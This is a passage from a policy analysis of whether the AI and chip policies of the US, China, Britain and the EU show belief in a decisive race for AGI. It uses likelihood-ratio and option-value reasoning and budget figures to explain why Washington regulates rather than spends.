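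The sceptics still have the stronger case for 2025 and 2026. Concealment could explain quiet speeches and missing data centres, but it doesn't explain why officials turned away foreign chips that a secret programme could have used. The travel limits are some evidence against the sceptics, but they are too recent to show whether Beijing's view is changing.

### How self-reliance explains the Chinese measures

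China's effort to make its own chips is much older than its companies' talk of AGI. Chan traces its two largest chip manufacturers to the 1990s and 2000, and describes a 2014 plan to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. American restrictions made the effort urgent, first when the first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using Taiwan's leading chip factory, and again when Biden introduced chip controls in 2022 and 2023. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project, but its aim is a supply chain that foreigners can't cut off.

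A government that feared only another cut-off would do almost everything Beijing has done. It would steer orders from Nvidia to Huawei, because domestic chipmakers improve when they have demanding customers, and help those customers with the higher electricity bills that result. It would be ready to restrict rare earth exports in retaliation, and it would try to keep engineers and advanced technology from leaving the country, in solar power as well as AI.

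The two explanations imply different policies if officials expect the race to end within a few years. Believers in a decisive prize would then want every Nvidia chip they could get, since a domestic industry that matured in 2032 would come too late. They would also stop releasing their best models once those models came close to the lead, and concentrate computing power in one or two laboratories. Beijing has restricted Nvidia chips and allowed model releases. Chan describes an industry in which many companies compete on efficiency, adoption and robots.

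A government that believed in a decisive AI prize but expected the race to last ten or 15 years would be much harder to identify, because it could sensibly prepare by pursuing self-sufficiency. China's record is therefore stronger evidence against belief in an imminent prize than against belief in a distant one.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no company that can match the leading American laboratories, but its government has used faster permits and priority access to computing power. In January 2025 it adopted a plan for "AI growth zones", where data centres get quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the national atomic energy authority, as the first site, and later added zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Ministers have promised cheaper electricity in some zones, and in 2025 they approved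 data centres near London that local councils had refused.

The British government also funds computers for AI research. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number planned for the American machine at Argonne. Researchers apply for time on it, and the government's plan proposed appointing directors who could assign public computing power to national priorities. This would give the government priority in using the machines, but no paying customers would be displaced.

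The EU both regulates AI developers and gives them similar help. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act also works as preemption, because it stops member countries from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them. The EU adopted this rule to keep a single market across its 27 countries.

By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and small firms privileged access. It also planned a law to simplify permits for data centres and a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Four American companies plan to spend about 30 times as much as that fund in 2026, so European officials can hardly expect these measures to win a race for lasting dominance.

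British and European governments might still believe in the prize and hope to depend less on whoever wins it. But a government that thinks it can't win has little reason to hurry, as Gan's lottery example showed. The more ordinary aims their officials give (growth, jobs and less reliance on foreign suppliers) are enough to explain what they have done.

### What the comparison does to each lever

The British and European examples make fast permits even weaker evidence of belief in a prize than they seemed from American history. In the earlier invented example of an easy measure, 70 percent of governments that didn't believe in a prize still adopted it. If 85 percent do, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.3 to about 1.06, and adoption raises the estimated probability of belief from 20 percent to only 21. Not adopting the measure also becomes weaker evidence against belief, lowering the estimate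 to 14 percent instead of 8.

| Lever | Use outside the United States | Ordinary reason there | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster energy and permits | British growth zones; planned EU law; Chinese discounts for domestic chips | Jobs, growth, support for chipmakers | Barely above 1 |
| Preemption | EU limits on national AI rules | A single market | Barely above 1 |
| Export controls | Chinese licences for rare earths, solar power and AI | Retaliation; protecting strong industries | Low, unless a government keeps them at serious cost to itself |
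| Secrecy | Chinese travel limits | Fear of poaching; old limits on state employees | Moderate, and higher for closing the best models |
| Priority claims on compute | Public computers in Britain and the EU | Access for researchers and start-ups | Barely above 1 for public machines; high for taking private compute for AI research |

Preemption is even weaker evidence abroad than at home, because China hardly needs it. The central government can overrule a province without a fight in parliament, so the absence of a Chinese campaign against local AI rules is no evidence of what the state believes about a decisive AI prize.

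Export controls and secrecy are still some evidence that a state believes in a decisive AI prize, depending on how far the government goes. China lists AI technologies in its catalogue and calls them vital to national security, but still lets most of them leave the country. Its travel limits restrict people more harshly than Washington has, but their employers can still publish the models they build. An American ban on publishing model weights, or a Chinese order to keep the best models at home, would therefore still be unusual.

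These governments did not choose their measures independently. China designed several of its measures in response to American ones, and American officials cite Chinese progress to justify their own. Britain published its plan for growth zones one day before Biden signed the order opening federal sites to data centres. The same few companies were asking governments on both sides of the Atlantic for land and electricity, which is a good reason to expect similar policies even from governments with quite different beliefs about the prize.

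## Why a government may regulate rather than spend

Britain and the EU are buying AI supercomputers with public money, although neither can expect to win a race for lasting dominance. The United States, whose officials talk of dominance, has relied mostly on orders and rules. This may be because American officials don't believe what they say, but a government may have several other reasons to regulate instead of spending, and most of them are consistent with firm belief in a decisive AI prize.

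### What Washington and the companies spend

The White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). This total includes AI work within programmes that mainly serve other purposes, such as cybersecurity. For core AI research, the White House requested $1.83 billion, 22 percent less than the estimated $2.36 billion provided in 2025. The request would have cut core AI funding by about a quarter at both the National Science Foundation and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

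The Pentagon has much larger plans for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which may be part of the same plan.

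In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined $650 billion or so of capital spending for the year (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026)). By the end of October, their forecasts had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent more than $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the White House's annual request for AI research about every 30 hours.

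| Federal money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI research, fiscal 2025 | $2.4 billion | Estimate based on what Congress approved |
| Core AI research, fiscal 2026 | $1.8 billion | President's request |
| All AI research, fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion | President's request |
| Energy Department AI, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | President's request, as reported by Winvale, a consultancy |
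| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | President's request |
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | President's request |

If Congress approved the AI Arsenal, federal AI spending would no longer look so small. The $29.5 billion request is about a quarter of the $120 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. At $50,000 for each chip and the equipment around it, the money would buy nearly 600,000 chips if none of it went on buildings. But the Pentagon wants AI for battle management, threat detection and logistics, and those uses would justify the spending even for a military that expected only a temporary edge.

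### What the budget figures leave out

The US government publishes its total intelligence budget, which was more than $100 billion in 2024, but not how it spends the money. If a tenth of it went to AI, that would be several times the published budget for AI research. Congress hid the Manhattan Project's funding in much the same way.

Tax breaks are public but don't appear in lists of AI spending. Since the tax law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year it buys it, instead of spreading the deduction over about six years. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion of federal tax at once. Under the ordinary schedule, it would save $4.2 billion in the first year and the rest later. At 5 percent interest, getting the money early is worth about $1.7 billion. If half of the four companies' 2026 spending qualified, getting the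 money early would be worth about $6 billion to them, more than twice the White House's request for AI research. But the same break applies to tractors and printing presses, so it shows little about what officials expect from AI.

Loans look smaller in the budget than they are, because the government records only the loss it expects. A $10 billion loan with an expected loss of 5 percent appears as $500 million. Kirti Gupta explains in the collection by Girishankar that the July 2025 order on data centres offers both loans and *offtake agreements*, which are promises to buy what a project produces. Such a promise may cost the government nothing for years but still persuade a bank to lend.

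Budgets also lag behind beliefs. The White House sent Congress its 2026 request in May 2025, two months before it published the AI Action Plan that the request is now supposed to support. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap law that runs to 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and eight days before it expired lawmakers still had not settled a full-year defence budget (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Under a stopgap, agencies generally continue at the previous year's level and cannot start new programmes. The Pentagon's Sovereign AI line had no earlier funding to continue.

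Even with these gaps, budget figures show what officials put first. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027 but pledged $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if Congress refused extra money, the department would consider buying fewer expensive traditional weapons to afford cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Giving up weapons that the armed services want would be a sacrifice, but it would show that officials believe in drones, not necessarily in a decisive prize.

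### Private money is already there

An official who firmly believed in the prize might see little use for federal money, because investors are already paying. An extra $10 billion would be about 1.5 percent of the $650 billion that the four companies planned to spend in February, and a smaller share of what they plan now. Time may matter more. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the same companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, which is growth of about 70 percent a year. If that growth continued and all their new equipment arrived a year sooner, the country would add about 70 percent more in any given year. No federal rule could save a full year, because the longest waits are for grid connections and power plants, but saving even a month or two would be worth more than the $10 billion.

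More money might not buy more machines. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. When equipment is scarce, a government that starts buying mostly takes chips from companies that would have bought them anyway.

If this explains Washington's restraint, we would expect governments to spend where private money is short, and the international comparison fits. Chinese companies have far less capital than American ones, and Chan reports that Beijing has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics among its main targets. Europe has no company on the scale of Microsoft or Google, and its governments are paying for public supercomputers. On this evidence, public spending on AI depends more on how much private investors provide than on how strongly a government believes in a decisive prize.

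The fit is poorer within the United States. According to Chan, American companies don't supply enough electricity, free models that anyone can download, or computing power for university researchers. The National Science and Technology Council says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", yet the White House asked for less of it. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital cannot replace public science, especially basic research. A believer in a decisive AI prize who expected the race to end within two or three years might reply that basic research would produce results too late.

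Investors may also change their minds. Worries about AI spending helped wipe about $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, in October (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). A government counting on private money to win lasting dominance would have reason to plan in case that money stopped. A promise to step in would cost nothing until then, but it would encourage companies to take bigger risks.

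### A president can sign a rule but not an appropriation

In *Power Without Persuasion* (2003), the political scientist William Howell argues that presidents achieve a great deal by acting alone. They move first, and a Congress that dislikes the result must assemble enough votes to undo it, usually over a veto. Spending, by contrast, needs Congress's approval first. A president who wanted to move fast on AI would therefore use orders and agency rules even if spending would work better. In June 2026, Axios reported that Congress was stalled on AI before the midterm elections and that the administration was filling the gap with executive action.

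Howell's argument implies that a president who believes in the prize would ask for money and Congress would refuse it. Something like this happened with the Pentagon's request. The administration put $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence plan into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* reports that the $350 billion included large sums for AI and autonomous weapons. All of the Sovereign AI money and at least some of the AI Arsenal money depended on the bill.

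Senior Republicans doubted the plan from the start. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending panel, preferred the regular annual bills. In November the House Armed Services chairman, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Republican senators then moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the annual bill (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*). They prioritised drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence system. Democrats take over the House in January, so Republicans will soon be unable to pass a reconciliation bill on Trump's terms.

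In its refusal, the committee objected to the method, not to AI. It wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time infusions of cash could not achieve its goals alone. The White House put AI in the riskier part of its request, but this does not show that it cared little about AI, because shipbuilding, munitions and Golden Dome depended on the same manoeuvre (Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*). Still, the White House could have moved the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI into its regular request of about $1.1 trillion, and it moved none of it.

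Howell's argument fails for civilian research, where Congress has approved more money than the president requested. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, and Congress approved $8.75 billion. The White House then requested only about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A president who wanted more AI research could have gotten it by not proposing these cuts.

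### Moving the cost off the budget

Some governments prefer rules because other people pay for them. In "Taxation by Regulation" (1971), the legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out that regulators often make companies do what a government could otherwise fund with taxes. A regulator might require a railway to keep running a loss-making line, and the railway's other customers would cover the loss through higher fares. The effect resembles a tax and a subsidy, but neither appears in the budget. Households subsidise AI in the same way when a utility spreads the cost of a new power line for data centres over all its customers.

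The political scientist Giandomenico Majone used a similar idea in the 1990s to explain the growth of European regulation. The European Commission's budget is about 1 percent of the EU's economic output, so it cannot expand much by spending. But it can write rules, and companies and national governments pay most of the cost of following them. Majone called the result a regulatory state.

The United States, by contrast, does not lack the means to spend. Its government is asking for $1.45 trillion for defence, although war with Iran has made money tighter. Posner's argument fits American chip policy better, since Nvidia bore the early losses from export controls and the Treasury paid almost nothing.

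A wish to save public money cannot fully explain why officials regulate rather than spend. If they wanted mainly to keep AI costs off the budget, they would favour any useful rule that companies could pay for. They would have required AI developers to protect their models from theft, for instance, because the developers could afford it and it would cost the Treasury little. Officials have instead offered voluntary help.

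### Waiting against committing

Rules are easier to undo than spending. The government reversed the H20 licence requirement in three months, but much of the money spent on a data centre cannot be recovered, because the chips lose most of their value within a few years. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) explains that someone who can postpone an irreversible investment holds an option, like an investor with the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing now gives up that option, so an investment that looks profitable may not be worth making yet.

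Suppose officials are considering a $100 billion public programme to build AI. The programme is worth $400 billion to them if a decisive prize is near and $20 billion if not. They could instead issue a temporary rule, such as a chip ban, and decide on the programme in a year, when they expect to know whether the prize is near. The rule protects enough of the country's lead that a programme started a year late would still be worth $300 billion if the prize is near.

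If there is a 30 percent chance that the prize is near, committing now is worth 0.3 × $400 billion + 0.7 × $20 billion − $100 billion, or $34 billion. Officials who wait will spend the money only if the prize turns out to be near, so waiting is worth 0.3 × ($300 billion − $100 billion), or $60 billion. They should therefore wait, even though committing now would also be worthwhile.

| Chance that the prize is near | Value of committing now | Value of a rule now and a decision in a year |
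|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$42 billion | $20 billion |
| 30% | $34 billion | $60 billion |
| 60% | $148 billion | $120 billion |

Committing now and waiting are equally good at a chance of about 44 percent, and above that officials should commit. Waiting is attractive because of the rule. Without it, if a late start cut the programme's value to $150 billion, waiting would be worth only $15 billion at a 30 percent chance, and officials should spend at once.

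This explains restraint in officials who take the prize seriously but are unsure of it, and in those who think it is many years away, but not in those who are nearly certain that the race will end soon. The argument also depends on officials being able to undo the rule's effects. That is only partly true of chip controls, because lifting them would not stop China's effort to make its own chips.

A government that was really waiting for more information would pay to get it. It would hire people to test the newest models, measure how much AI speeds up research and follow progress abroad. If officials had that information and still did nothing, waiting would no longer explain their inaction.

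### Rules that companies ask for

Companies may prefer a helpful rule to a grant. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that an established industry will seldom ask for cash because cash attracts new competitors who share it. A grant of a few hundred million dollars also means little to an AI company that is spending $200 billion a year, while a faster permit or a federal law that overrides the laws of 50 states could be worth a great deal.

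Lobbying explains faster permits and the campaign against state AI laws well, since the largest companies wanted both. It does not explain rules that hurt powerful companies, such as the core ban on selling advanced chips to China, which has remained in place despite four years of pressure from Nvidia. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic also hurt a company, but officials withdrew it within three weeks.

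Officials can believe in the prize and still give companies what they want, so lobbying alone is weak evidence about belief. Cases where winning the race and pleasing companies require different policies are more useful, because officials who believe in the prize would be willing to annoy the companies, at least when the benefit was large.

### Doubt about the prize

The remaining explanation is that officials expect AI to be very useful but do not think the first country to reach AGI will gain lasting dominance. Navin Girishankar of CSIS read the July 2025 Action Plan this way, as a confident and probably low-risk bet on AI as a "general purpose technology". A government that makes that bet will clear obstacles for companies, buy AI for the army and promote American exports, but see no need for a crash programme.

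This official is hard to tell from a believer who relies on private capital, because both remove obstacles and let companies spend. They differ in what they would do about a small gap that the market leaves open and a rival could use.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Could a firm believer act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private money is enough | Public money fills the gaps that investors leave | Yes |
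| Congress controls spending | The president asks for money and Congress refuses | Yes |
| Rules shift costs to others | Officials require companies to pay for anything useful | Yes |
| Rules are reversible | Officials pay for information, then commit when it arrives | Yes, if the prize seems distant |
| Companies want rules | Officials drop measures that companies oppose | Yes, but not where the companies' wishes endanger the lead |
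| Officials doubt the prize | Officials neglect even cheap and necessary steps | No |

### Small sums that only a government can spend

Winning an AI race takes some work that requires public employees. Companies will not hire inspectors to catch people smuggling their chips, and a private auditor cannot order an intelligence agency to share what it knows about foreign hackers. These tasks cost little, so an official who believed in a decisive AI prize would have little reason to neglect them.

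A government's refusal to adopt a measure is more informative when the measure costs little. Suppose spending $10 billion on public data centres would raise the American chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. By the algebra earlier in this report, officials who refuse to build them value the prize at less than $10 trillion, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist. Many officials who believe in the prize might value it at less than that. If spending $50 million on inspectors would raise the chance by the same amount, officials who refuse to hire them value the prize at less than $50 billion, which is less than the four companies now spend in a month.

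The inspectors could plausibly have a larger effect than the AI Arsenal, because smugglers may have taken roughly a million restricted chips to China, more than the whole Arsenal would buy. Yet the think tank CNAS reported in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Matthew Borman, writing in Girishankar's collection that July, asked whether the Commerce Department had the resources for the closer monitoring that the Action Plan promised.

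The White House tried to fix part of this in its 2026 budget, which asked to raise the Bureau's funding by more than half. Congress granted a smaller increase. The request is modest evidence of belief in a decisive AI prize, since an administration that distrusts China would also want more inspectors for machine tools and aircraft parts. More staff would also have made little difference in the Megaspeed case if, as reported, the department paused its own investigation.

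The record on model testing is weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute spent an estimated $47.1 million on all its core AI research in 2025, and the White House requested $47.8 million for 2026. Britain has no leading AI company, but its AI Security Institute had about £66 million in 2025, nearly twice as much. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to let the government examine certain new models before release, which requires staff who can examine them. Axios reported that month that the administration was losing technical experts, including a senior adviser in the National Cyber Director's office.

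Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that three weeks after those June directives, the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated line for the AI software it had just told agencies to adopt. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey's company sells such software and would gain from a dedicated line. Agencies can sometimes pay for new tasks from general funds, but the war with Iran had drained the accounts that normally pay for military software, so commanders had to choose between AI tools and training.

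Security at the AI laboratories is the most revealing case. The AI Arsenal would include hardened data centres built to the standard for the most sensitive intelligence, so the Pentagon has worked out how to protect its own machines and asked for the money. No public request of similar ambition covers the companies' laboratories, although they hold the best models and would be a thief's first target. Companies can pay for guards and better software, but they will base their spending on how much a theft would hurt them, not the country. Protecting staff from foreign intelligence services also takes counter-intelligence officers, whom only the government employs.

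None of the innocent explanations accounts well for these omissions. Private investors have no reason to pay for the government's inspectors. Congress has tended to give science agencies more than the president requested, and an extra $50 million would be a tiny addition to the federal budget. Officials who are waiting for better information have the greatest need for model testers, and can let them go if the prize turns out to be distant. Lobbying might explain the gaps, since Nvidia has little to gain from more inspectors and AI companies may not want officials inside their laboratories. But giving in on such small matters would show that the president valued the companies' goodwill more than the protection.

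The best defence of the officials is that nobody chose to regulate rather than spend. A $50 million budget line may never reach anyone senior enough to connect it with the race against China, and governments neglect plenty of things they care about. Roosevelt's officials avoided this problem by giving Groves the authority to get whatever the bomb project needed, down to individual orders of equipment. The classified budget may also fund laboratory security teams that outsiders cannot see. Neglect became a weaker excuse after the Megaspeed scandal put chip smuggling on the front pages in November 2026, so the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due early in 2027, will be the first that officials draw up knowing where the gaps are.
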